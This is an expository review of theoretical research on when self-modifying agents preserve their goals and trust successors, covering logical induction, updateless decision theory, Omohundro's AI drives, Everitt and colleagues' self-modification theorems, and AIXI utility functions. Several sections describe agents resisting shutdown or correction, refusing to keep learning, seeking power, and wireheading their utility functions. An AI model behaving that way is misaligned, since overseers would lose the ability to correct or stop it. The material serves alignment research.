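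The algorithm finds these prices by brute force. With 20 statements and prices in whole cents, there are 101²⁰ (about 10⁴⁰) possible price lists. For each list, the algorithm may have to check about a million combinations of true and false statements. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain halves every day.

A better search method could help, but no logical inductor can calculate its prices in polynomial time. If one could, an efficient trader could calculate them too. The trader could then exploit the earlier example of a share that pays $1 if its own price on day n is below 30¢. It works out the price in advance, then places a fixed order to buy one share if the price is below 30¢ or to sell one otherwise. These orders don't react to the displayed price, so they satisfy the continuity requirement. The trader makes at least 30¢ on every bet. If it waits for each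 bet to be settled before making another, it never has more than 70¢ at risk, and its profits grow without limit.

So a logical inductor is computable, unlike the probabilities of Christiano and colleagues, but it is far from usable by a bounded agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that an inductor can run faster if it is protected only against faster traders, such as those that need at most about n² steps on day n. The argument about the 30¢ share also applies to these traders, so the inductor must still do more work than the traders it guards against. Even in the limit, a bounded A1 that used this method could count on its prices only to reflect the patterns that reasoners with less computing power than A1 could find.

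## When expected-utility agents leave their successors unchanged

A1 may accept everything A0 will believe and still want to change how A0 chooses. So we also need to know when an expected-utility maximiser would leave its later decisions open and when it would rather fix them in advance.

### An inductor that won't hand over to a simpler program

In *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about his research plans, Abram Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for agents that choose by logical induction. Eisenstat's agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, forever. A continuous utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each infinite sequence of choices. Each day the agent uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate the utility of choosing 0 or 1 and then continuing as itself, and it takes the action with the higher estimate.

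Now let B be another program that can quickly calculate its choice for any day without looking at the agent's prices. The agent could let B choose for the next c days and then take back control. Eisenstat proves that, for any fixed c and under one assumption, any gain the agent expects from doing this shrinks towards 0 as the days go by.

With a continuous utility function, this could be true trivially, because late choices hardly affect utility. Eisenstat therefore measures each day's gain relative to a bound on how much the remaining choices can change utility.

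For c = 3, the proof compares four plans:

| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| 2 | B | agent | agent | agent |
| 3 | B | B | agent | agent |
| 4 | B | B | B | agent |

Each plan is at least as good as the next, up to the shrinking error:

1. Plans 1 and 2 differ only in who chooses today. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate, so B's action can't have a higher one.
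2. Plans 2 and 3 differ only in who chooses tomorrow. If B chooses today, then tomorrow the agent will compare its own action with B's and will rate its own at least as highly. An inductor's estimate today is close to what it expects its estimate to be tomorrow, so today it also rates plan 2 at least as highly as plan 3.
3. The same argument, moved one day later, covers plans 3 and 4.

The agent's rule compares specific actions, "choose 0" and "choose 1", but the plans contain "the agent chooses, whatever that turns out to be". Eisenstat therefore assumes that the estimate for the open-ended description approaches the estimate for the action the agent actually takes. The assumption must hold even if someone else made the last few choices.

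### Where the argument stops

The proof has to replace "B's choice tomorrow" with a definite 0 or 1, so the agent must be able to calculate B's choices. B also can't respond to what it observes, because the agent would then have to simulate B's surroundings as well. The agent therefore learns to prefer itself to another program only if it could run that program, whereas Vingean reflection concerns successors whose choices the agent can't calculate.

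The agent also has to replace its own later choice with a definite action for every recent history that B might have produced. There are 2^c such histories, or 1024 for c = 10 and more than a billion for c = 30. For a fixed c, all the estimates eventually become accurate. If c grows with time, new histories keep arriving, and the agent may never have accurate estimates for all of them at once. It may then never start a plan that it is sure would work if carried through, because it might give up partway.

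Another limit comes from treating utility as a function of the agent's choices. This lets the agent calculate what a different choice would have earned, but it can't account for anything that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave $1,000 in an open box untouched. An agent that holds the contents fixed always finds that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. It learns to take both, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

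The agent could instead estimate utility conditional on taking a given series of actions. But if the series consists of ten unusual actions, each of which the agent takes independently 1% of the time, its probability is 10⁻²⁰. Calculating the conditional estimate involves dividing by this probability, which magnifies even tiny errors in the prices.

Some environments make the assumption false. Suppose the environment runs a copy of the agent, gives a utility of 0 for the action the copy chooses, and gives 1 for the other. The agent's estimate for "I choose" is then 0. But it considers itself about equally likely to choose either action, so its estimate for each particular action is about ½. If the environment would keep running the old copy after a rewrite, the agent has an excellent reason to replace itself. Improving the decision rule would not help, because the environment penalizes agents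 for having that rule.

Several difficulties concern what the agent can learn and remember. It sees the results only of the actions it takes, so it has little evidence about what rewriting its code would do. It also needs a record of its past choices, because without one, traders who consider every mathematical statement can't find the few that describe the agent's situation. If a later version will have forgotten something the present version knows, the present version has less reason to adopt the later one's estimates.

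### A proof that looks one step ahead

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a follow-up post, avoids the long chain of comparisons. At each step, a program produces an action and also the program that will act next. The post argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same, forever, provided that it breaks ties in their favour and four conditions hold:

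- The agent's estimate for "I act" equals its estimate for the action it takes.
- The world is fair, in the sense that it isn't bad news about an action to learn that the agent's own rule selects it.
- The agent can calculate what a rival program would do next, and can therefore copy it.
- Its present estimates, on the supposition that it will take a certain action next, match the estimates it expects to have then on the same supposition.

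To illustrate the need for copying, the post describes a world that rewards a certain dance. The agent half remembers the steps, and it has a program that performs them perfectly. If it can run the program ahead of time, it can copy each movement and keep its own decision rule. If it can't, it does better by handing control to the program. A1 usually can't run a smarter successor ahead of time, so the copying condition fails in the case that matters most. The proof then doesn't show whether A1's goal would survive the handover.

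The other conditions also cause problems. The proof treats them as exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies such equalities only approximately and in the limit. The agent needs to try unusual actions occasionally for its estimates of them to make sense, but the proof fails if it ever takes an action other than the one with the highest estimate. One reader called the fourth condition unreasonable. The author replied that it needs to hold only for suppositions that the agent will have settled by the next step, but admitted being less confident in the condition than before.

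### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues start from an agent with ordinary probabilities and postpone the problem of unfinished calculations. They say that A1 trusts A0 if A1 doesn't prefer to modify A0 when given the chance. Whether A1 trusts A0 therefore depends on which modifications are available. In their theorems, A1 and A0 are the same agent at two different decisions, with the same utility function and the same prior (the probabilities it had before observing anything).

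A policy is a table that gives an action for every possible observation, and observations include the agent's memories. Some actions modify the agent. For example, a robot at a reservoir might solder a new connection in itself in the morning that makes it open the gates if it rains that evening. Each such action has a counterpart that doesn't modify the agent, such as moving the soldering iron in the same way without making the connection.

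This lets us describe what an agent with a self-modifying policy will actually do. We replace the soldering with its double and write the result directly into the table: "pretend to solder in the morning, and open the gates if it rains in the evening". Demski and colleagues call this the effective policy. It is well defined only if modifications always work as intended, don't conflict, and don't set off further modifications without end.

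An expected-utility agent can want to modify itself even if nothing is wrong with its goal or its beliefs. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates its probabilities refuses, because paying would lose it $10 and gain it nothing. So before the flip, it would want to modify itself to pay after heads.

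Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An agent that follows UDT chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before its current observation. It still calculates expected utility with its prior after seeing the coin, so it pays.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

Dai's theory has two versions. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses a separate action for each observation o:

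action at o = the a that maximises E(u | I do a when I observe o)

In UDT 1.1, it chooses the entire table in a single step:

policy = the π that maximises E(u | my policy is π)

In both formulas, u is the agent's utility and E is the value expected under its prior.

Any tiling theorem requires the assumption that the world is fair, since a world could penalize every agent that leaves itself unchanged. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could have walked another way, but not for being written in a particular programming language. For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

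Their first theorem is that an agent that follows UDT 1.1 in a fair world never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that leads to the same behaviour without it, so by fairness the two have the same expected utility. The self-modifying policy therefore can't be better than every alternative. It can be equally good, so the theorem doesn't prevent an indifferent agent from modifying itself.

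This result doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle. A1 has already decided, in a single calculation, what A0 will do in every situation, so A0 has no decisions left to make and A1 doesn't need to trust A0's judgment. A bounded agent also couldn't do this calculation. Ten sensors that each read 0 or 1 can produce 1024 different observations. With two actions for each observation, there are 2^1024 possible policies, a number with 309 digits.

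### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 looks more promising, because the agent makes each choice while unsure about its other choices. Dai noticed that this uncertainty can also make it fail. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. It knows that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

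Let q be the probability that the agent assigns to pressing red in the other round. Pressing red now is worth 5q dollars, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better if q is above ⅔. An agent whose prior gives q = 0.8 values red at $4 and green at $2, so it presses red. It reasons the same way in the other round and ends up with $5. Its pessimistic prediction about itself was correct only because it acted on that prediction. UDT 1.1 avoids this outcome by comparing complete policies and choosing green in both rounds.

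In the first round, this UDT 1.0 agent would choose to modify itself, because an action that presses green now and forces it to press green later is worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red. So UDT 1.0 doesn't tile here, and a tiling theorem for it has to exclude such problems.

The paper's second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own action. The button problem violates this assumption, because pressing green in both rounds is the better policy but the agent rates each green press below a red one. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only through a bold assumption that its decisions are good, not because of how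 it makes them.

### Trusting a choice that hasn't been made

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. Call the present decision the morning choice and the later one the evening choice. The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* A modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not itself a modification.
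- *Fine-grained fairness.* Modifying oneself in the morning is worth exactly as much as performing the harmless double and then taking the fixed action in the evening.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* Among all pairs of a morning and an evening action, one has the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent assumes only that its evening action will be the evening half of the best pair, whichever action that is. With a suitable morning action, it then expects at least as much utility as the best pair gives.
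- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the evening action that looks best on its own is also the evening half of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that in each situation it will take the action that UDT 1.0 selects. It doesn't need to know which action that is.

Now suppose that in the morning the agent can make a modification m, which would fix its evening action. The proof goes as follows:

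1. By fine-grained fairness, m is worth the same as a pair of actions, namely its harmless double in the morning and the fixed action in the evening.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair whose morning action is not a modification.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action combined with "in the evening I take the evening half of the best pair".
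4. By action coordination, this evening half is the same as "the evening action that looks best on its own".
5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will take the evening action that looks best on its own. Supposing it adds nothing, so what remains is the value of the best ordinary morning action.

So the modification m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The argument fails at line 4 in the button problem, because red looks best on its own but green is part of the best pair.

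Unlike the first theorem, this one satisfies the Vingean principle. Lines 3 to 5 use only the fact that the agent will follow a certain rule in the evening, not what it will do, much as Deep Blue's programmers relied on the way it searched. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, needed a stronger form of coordination, in which learning one of the agent's actions never changes which other action is best. This requirement would exclude most tasks in which two decisions have to fit together.

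### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem covers only self-modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation, which Demski and colleagues acknowledge is a severe limit. An agent that overwrites its program with a new one changes its responses to a vast number of observations at once. Demski and colleagues expect that the limit can be relaxed a good deal, but not removed for agents that learn from experience. If a change affects infinitely many later responses, the agent can't observe all its consequences in any finite time.

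Demski and colleagues also criticise the assumption of faith in joint argmax. Suppose A1 would value three possible evening moves in a chess game at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 if it worked them out, but hasn't yet compared them. It might then value "whichever move turns out to be best" at only 0.6. The assumption fails, and A1 could gain by forcing the move worth 0.7. To satisfy the assumption, A1 must value its unknown best move at 0.7 or more. Demski and colleagues call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A1 doesn't have to know its later action, but it must value that action as highly as if it did.

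This is easy for an agent with ordinary probabilities, because such an agent is logically omniscient and has already worked out which move is best. But that also means it has no use for a successor that thinks better. The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The reflective probabilities of Christiano and colleagues would allow such expectations without contradiction, but no program can compute those probabilities.

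### A prior for an agent that is still calculating

Demski and colleagues want to replace the omniscient prior with a logical inductor, which raises a problem for UDT. If the agent used the inductor's arbitrary early prices as its prior, it would keep carrying out commitments it would have made when it knew almost nothing.

They look for a way out in a variant of the problem with the predictor and the coin. The coin may now be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice flips. If ten practice flips all land heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is 11/12.

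In one version of the problem, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these ten flips. Being willing to pay then has an expected value of 100 × 1/12 − 10 × 11/12, a loss of about 83 cents, so the agent should refuse. In another, the chance of the $100 prize depends on how the agent would act after every possible set of practice flips, weighted by probability. Paying after ten heads then also improves the agent's chance of the prize when the practice flips come out differently and the coin favours tails, so it should pay no matter what the practice flips show.

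So UDT already uses evidence whenever the predictor does. In general, a UDT agent acts as if it had updated on an observation if its choice after that observation has almost no effect on what happens after other observations. Demski and colleagues would like it to treat the results of its own calculations the same way. Poor early prices would then do little harm, because the agent would use what it had worked out later unless it had a good reason not to.

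This requires deciding what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose the agent's whole list of beliefs. But an inductor prices only finitely many statements on any day, and a statement listing all those prices is much longer than any of the statements priced. In unpublished work, Eisenstat suggested giving these long statements probabilities too, chosen so that learning tomorrow's price list turns today's prices into tomorrow's by the ordinary rules of probability. Today's price must then be the average of the possible prices for tomorrow. For example, if tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 50¢ or 70¢, today's is 60¢.

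Eisenstat's conditions are not strict enough. An agent could meet them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, and it would then have given probability 0 to every change in price that occurs. Demski and colleagues suggest two more conditions. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general statement should believe each instance to the same degree, however long the instance is. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work for an agent that is still calculating. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

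### What has followed

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions that always work. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its later computation, according to *understanding trust project update*, his report on the year. This is closer to a real machine, where an accident such as a spilled drink can change a program too. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. In his working notes (abramdemski, 2025), he traces it to Scott Garrabrant's idea of strengthening the theorems through communication between instances of UDT, and reports that his first informal proof was wrong.

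The unreviewed note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is more ambitious and tries to remove omniscience from the third theorem. Its first step is sound and easy to check. The proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, at line 3, so if that assumption is off by at most 0.05, the agent prefers a modification by at most 0.05.

The note argues that this error fades with experience. It considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same pair of decisions and keeps track of what each pair of actions earns. In one version, the agent commits to trying every pair infinitely often, but ever more rarely. In a repeated button game, it would thus discover that pressing green in both rounds pays $10. Fairness also lets it learn what a modification is worth without making it, by trying the ordinary actions that would have the same effect. The note concludes that the agent's preference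 for modifying itself, averaged over all rounds so far, approaches 0.

Even if the proofs are correct, this falls well short of what A1 needs. An average can approach 0 while the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and one permanent modification could make it lose the goal. The agent also has to try every pair of actions, including disastrous ones, and what each pair earns has to stay stable from round to round. According to the note, an agent that decides only once can't learn by exploration, and A1 may have only one decision when it hands over a reservoir.

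The claim to have removed omniscience is doubtful for other reasons too. Several proofs rely on the extra conditions on long statements that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would suffice. In the argument about learning, the agent picks its morning and evening actions together from a single table of estimates. This solves the button problem, but it is close to how UDT 1.1 chooses, and it leaves little of the separate later decision that A1 was supposed to trust. The note also keeps the restriction to modifications that fix a single response.

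### Keeping the top level fixed

Demski's research programme aims at trust between people and machines as well as between machines. People need to know when they can leave decisions to an AI system, and a system that trusted people in his sense would not want to interfere when they decide to change it or switch it off. But he thinks researchers could completely solve the problem of an AI system trusting its successor and still learn little about when people can trust AI, because the solution would probably assume that the system's values are exactly specified. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at the MATS mentoring programme for researchers, he now asks when one learning process with limited rationality should come to trust another.

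In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader proposed an easier version of the problem, in which the learning algorithm at the top level of a system never changes but what it learns can become very powerful. The reader counted current deep learning as an example, and thought it might be easier to prove or argue that such a system will have desirable properties than to solve full self-improvement. The operating system whose updates can't alter its replacement mechanism is a simple case of such a system.

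Demski replied that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probabilities looked strong enough and required solutions that were less suspicious. He would rather prove properties of the whole system, including that those properties tile, than have an agent prove that every action is safe. He answered the reader's worry about Löb's theorem but not the suggestion to hold the top level fixed.

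Someone else asked how anyone could be confident that such a system would not improve itself. The reader hoped for arguments about what the learning process converges to. The response was that interesting systems take too long to converge for this to help, and that a learning algorithm nobody fully understands might produce agents inside itself with their own views on self-improvement. The reader thought that good guarantees for the whole system would also have to keep any such agents contained, but agreed that nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees.

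An agent that can't edit its learning algorithm could still build a second machine that runs a different one. The naturalistic principle was meant to close this loophole, which supports the sceptical side. To rule it out, the designers must either prevent the agent from building such machines or show that it wouldn't want to, and the second option brings back the tiling problem.

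## Goals of free choice and the motive to keep them

The tiling theorems for updateless agents assume that A1 and A0 have the same utility function. But A1 could write a different one for A0, or for itself. Whether it would want to depends on the kind of goal it has and on how it evaluates its own future.

### Reward signals and chosen goals

AIXI, the uncomputable ideal learner, gets its goal from outside as a reward, a number it receives with each observation. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI doesn't know how its environment produces rewards. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and no other agent has a higher expected total reward under this weighting. Designers can set AIXI many different tasks by choosing when to reward it, but AIXI pursues the reward rather than the tasks themselves.

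*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, illustrates the difference with a chess robot that keeps a register of the games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing, but changing the register doesn't help if its goal is to win games.

A goal of the second kind is a utility function over states of the world. Utility can also be defined over histories, which are full lists of the agent's actions and percepts (whatever its sensors receive). Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that reward is then the special case in which a history's utility is the last reward in it. Because histories include actions, the designers could assign a utility of 0 to every history in which the robot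 edits its register. This helps only if they can recognise tampering from the list of actions.

An agent with a goal other than reward can still go wrong if it judges success by inputs it can fake. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four kinds of agents a "delusion box" that let them control their own inputs. The box undermined the goals of the agents that sought rewards, fixed goals or correct predictions. Only the agent that sought knowledge behaved as expected.

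### Why an agent would resist a new goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. An agent evaluates a change of goal with its current utility function, which will usually give a low score to a future spent pursuing something else. Agents pass on their goals to successors for the same reason.

Omohundro describes an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them. The changed agent would be very successful by its own standard, but the present agent gives this no weight in its decision, because it values books and not the satisfaction of its later self. An agent can reject even a mild change for the same reason. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says the chess robot would resist an extra goal of playing checkers, because it would then play less chess.

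Omohundro also lists exceptions. An agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero has to change that function to succeed. If storing the function takes a lot of memory, an agent might delete parts it never expects to use. An agent might also give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm it, and show its new code to a rival as a deterrent.

Threats and bargains can also lead an agent to change its goal. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 100 games if people leave it alone, 60 if it agrees to divide its time between chess and checkers, and none if they switch it off. If they will switch it off for refusing, it accepts the new goal. In all these cases the agent decides according to its present goal, so changing that goal is consistent with Omohundro's argument when the change serves the goal it already has.

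### Three ways to evaluate a future self

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem and found that it depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. In their model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can always keep its current one. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's abilities by allowing any modification at any time.

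Their example is a chess program that plays by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. To add some numbers, suppose it has two games left to play. Its present function, u, gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Careful play wins 60% of the time, and careless play wins 10%.

The program plays the first game carefully, and with the same action it can install the new function, u′. An agent with u′ has no reason to play well, so let us assume that it would play the second game carelessly. Everitt and colleagues discount later utility, but two steps are few enough to leave that out. The program could evaluate its options in three ways:

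| Agent | Function that scores the games | Who it assumes will play the second game | Keep u | Install u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The newly selected one | Makes no difference here | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Ignorant | The present one | An agent that plays as it does now | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Realistic | The present one | The agent as modified | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |

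The hedonistic agent installs u′. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, selecting a function that always gives the maximum is optimal whatever else it does. In the worst case, the changed agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and it may be hard for people to stop it.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal. It judges the future by its present goal but overlooks how the modification would affect its later choices, so it might install u′ by accident. It would then expect to win 1.2 games but win only 0.7 on average. Similarly, a robot might damage its own circuits because it never considered that this would affect its later behaviour.

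Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal, because it uses its current utility function to score what the modified agent would actually do.

### The theorem for realistic agents

Write Q(h, a) for the expected utility, by the agent's original goal, of taking action a after history h. Q takes into account how any modification contained in a would affect later actions. Let π₁ be the agent's original policy, and suppose that it always maximises Q. Let πₜ be the policy the agent is using at step t, after whatever modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every history h that the agent's own choices lead to,

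Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

So the agent may rewrite itself, but by its original goal, whatever it does is as good as what the original agent would have done. The proof is by induction:

1. At step 1 the agent uses π₁, which is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose that the agent acts optimally at step t, yet installs a policy that would make a worse choice than π₁ after some percept e.
3. It could have taken the same outward action and installed π₁ instead. This would have been at least as good after every other percept, and strictly better after e.
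4. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the alternative had a higher expected utility. This contradicts the assumption that it acted optimally at step t.

The theorem allows modifications that make no practical difference. For example, the agent could install a policy that plays terribly in positions its own moves will never lead to. But no optimal policy makes a harmful modification, so it doesn't matter how the agent breaks ties. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 only that *some* optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues note that this weaker result is true of ignorant agents too, so it gives little protection.

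### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on which modifications it has made. This requirement resembles the fairness assumption for updateless agents, and it excludes some of Omohundro's exceptions. One is a rival who reads the agent's code and backs down, because the world then reacts to the agent's modifications. Another is a goal about the stored utility function, because the agent's utility then depends on its modifications.

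The assumption that π₁ is optimal matters more for Vingean reflection. In the chess example, it means that no player could win more than 60% of the games, so no successor could play better than the program does. The program could still adopt code that finds the same moves faster. A1, by contrast, builds A0 because A0 will make better choices than A1 can work out. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem fails for agents that are not perfectly rational.

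A realistic agent also keeps a bad goal and resists correction. Everitt and colleagues add that if its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning, because it judges later functions by the first. It may also remove any rule that makes it try unusual actions to learn, since such actions usually lower its expected utility in the short run.

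### Which goals an ideal agent can have

Everitt and colleagues sum discounted utilities over time steps, which restricts the possible goals. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow AIXI to have any continuous utility function over histories, meaning one in which very late events hardly matter. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, had already explored replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function, but Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to treat a general class of such functions rigorously.

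They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. To show why they need continuity, they describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and at step 11 about 0.909. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step always earns more, so no policy is optimal. The wine collector whose bottle improves every year has the same problem.

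Designers also have to decide how much utility the agent assigns to a history that ends. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are programs. Some of them eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next.

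The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at every step and receives that number as a reward, but each choice of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward has weight ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛, and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

If the missing probability means death, always choosing 2 is worth

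2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = ⅔,

so the agent should choose 1. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter have the agent assume the worst continuation that the rules allow. The smallest possible reward is 1, so even the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should prefer it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they also doubt that ignorance justifies such pessimism.

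The ignorance interpretation makes the values somewhat easier to compute. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below, although it can't in general tell how close its estimate is. This still takes far more computation than a bounded agent has.

Great intelligence doesn't determine an ideal agent's goal, since the same learning method can serve any continuous utility function. Wyeth and Hutter wanted this freedom to choose the goal partly because an AIXI that maximises rewards would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, no matter what they rewarded. The freedom doesn't remove that danger by itself. Omohundro's chess robot has the sole goal of winning at chess, but it would still resist being switched off and take resources from others.

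This freedom also doesn't guarantee that the agent will *keep* its goal. AIXI is defined as if nothing in the world could overwrite its policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare this setup to a person playing a video game. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents designed with such a boundary between agent and world are typically ignorant. Versions of AIXI with reflective oracles remove the boundary, but it's still unclear how they would treat self-improvement.

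### When the world model changes

A utility function over histories of percepts and actions remains well defined even if a learning agent completely revises its picture of the world, because the agent will still have the same sensors and possible actions. But percepts are only evidence of what the designers care about, and an agent may be able to fake them.

A goal about the world itself avoids this but depends on the agent's model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent still has its old utility function but can't apply it to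 anything it now believes exists.

The remedy that de Blanc tries is to translate new states into old ones. His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a translation in each direction, such that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best result of ten runs translates the five cells like this:

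| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The utility of a new cell is the average utility of the old cells it might correspond to. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as expected. But if the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would have utility 1 and the middle cell about ½, although nothing in the original goal supports giving half credit for the middle.

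De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and would take too much computation for large ones. His program also found several solutions that no small change could improve, so a less thorough search might settle on a different translation and therefore a different goal.

Omohundro's argument relies on the present goal to score the alternatives, so it can't help A1 choose a translation when what that goal means in the new model is still undecided. Yet a smarter A0 is likely to need a new model, and A1 can't write the translation beforehand if it doesn't know what A0 will discover. A1 would have to give A0 a general rule for translating goals and trust the rule without seeing its results.

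### Handing over a goal that the agent can't state

The theorems also assume that A1 can copy its utility function exactly. Discussing robust delegation, Demski and Garrabrant point out that people and AI systems may not fully understand their own goals. If A1 can't write down exactly what it wants, it will struggle to guarantee that A0 pursues the same goal.

A small error in the stated goal can matter more as the successor gets smarter. Suppose the stated goal scores ordinary plans correctly, all below 100, but gives 1000 points to one worthless plan in a million. An A0 that considers 100 plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan, while an A0 that considers ten million almost certainly finds one and chooses it because it has the highest score.

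One precaution is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of a trusted collection of plans. If the worthless plans are equally rare in that collection, they raise its average score by only 0.001. Restricting the choice to the top 1% can increase this error at most a hundredfold, to 0.1. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization tiles. Always taking the highest-scoring plan looks better by the stated goal, so a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build successors that quantilize.

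A1 could instead tell A0 to find out what A1 wants and do that. Demski and Garrabrant compare A0 to someone trying to help a toddler, whose wishes may be confused or based on false beliefs about the world. A0 might also change A1's wishes to make them easier to satisfy, for example with a drug that makes people want only more of the drug.

People may be unable to state their goals as utility functions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms judge what is good for them by many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and that no single utility function can replace them. This complexity makes it unlikely that anyone could write such a function down, but it doesn't show that none exists, because a utility function over whole histories can depend on context in any way.

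Omohundro expects self-improving systems to make their goals explicit, because unclear or inconsistent preferences lead them to waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without being better off. Giving up any one of these preferences would make the person consistent. Their favourite city would then be New York, Chicago or Memphis, depending on which preference they gave up, and their present preferences don't determine which one that should be.

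## Agents that model their equals with reflective oracles

AIXI can have any continuous utility function, but it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. It therefore can't consider even the simplest kind of successor, an exact copy. Reflective oracles remove this limit, though no computer can implement one.

### Why AIXI can't model another AIXI

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which includes a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the programs that could produce percepts in response to its actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As percepts arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them. This method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing this way.

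To predict the next percept, AIXI has to determine what each program will output next, but some programs run forever without producing anything. No program can identify all of these, so AIXI isn't a program and isn't one of its own hypotheses.

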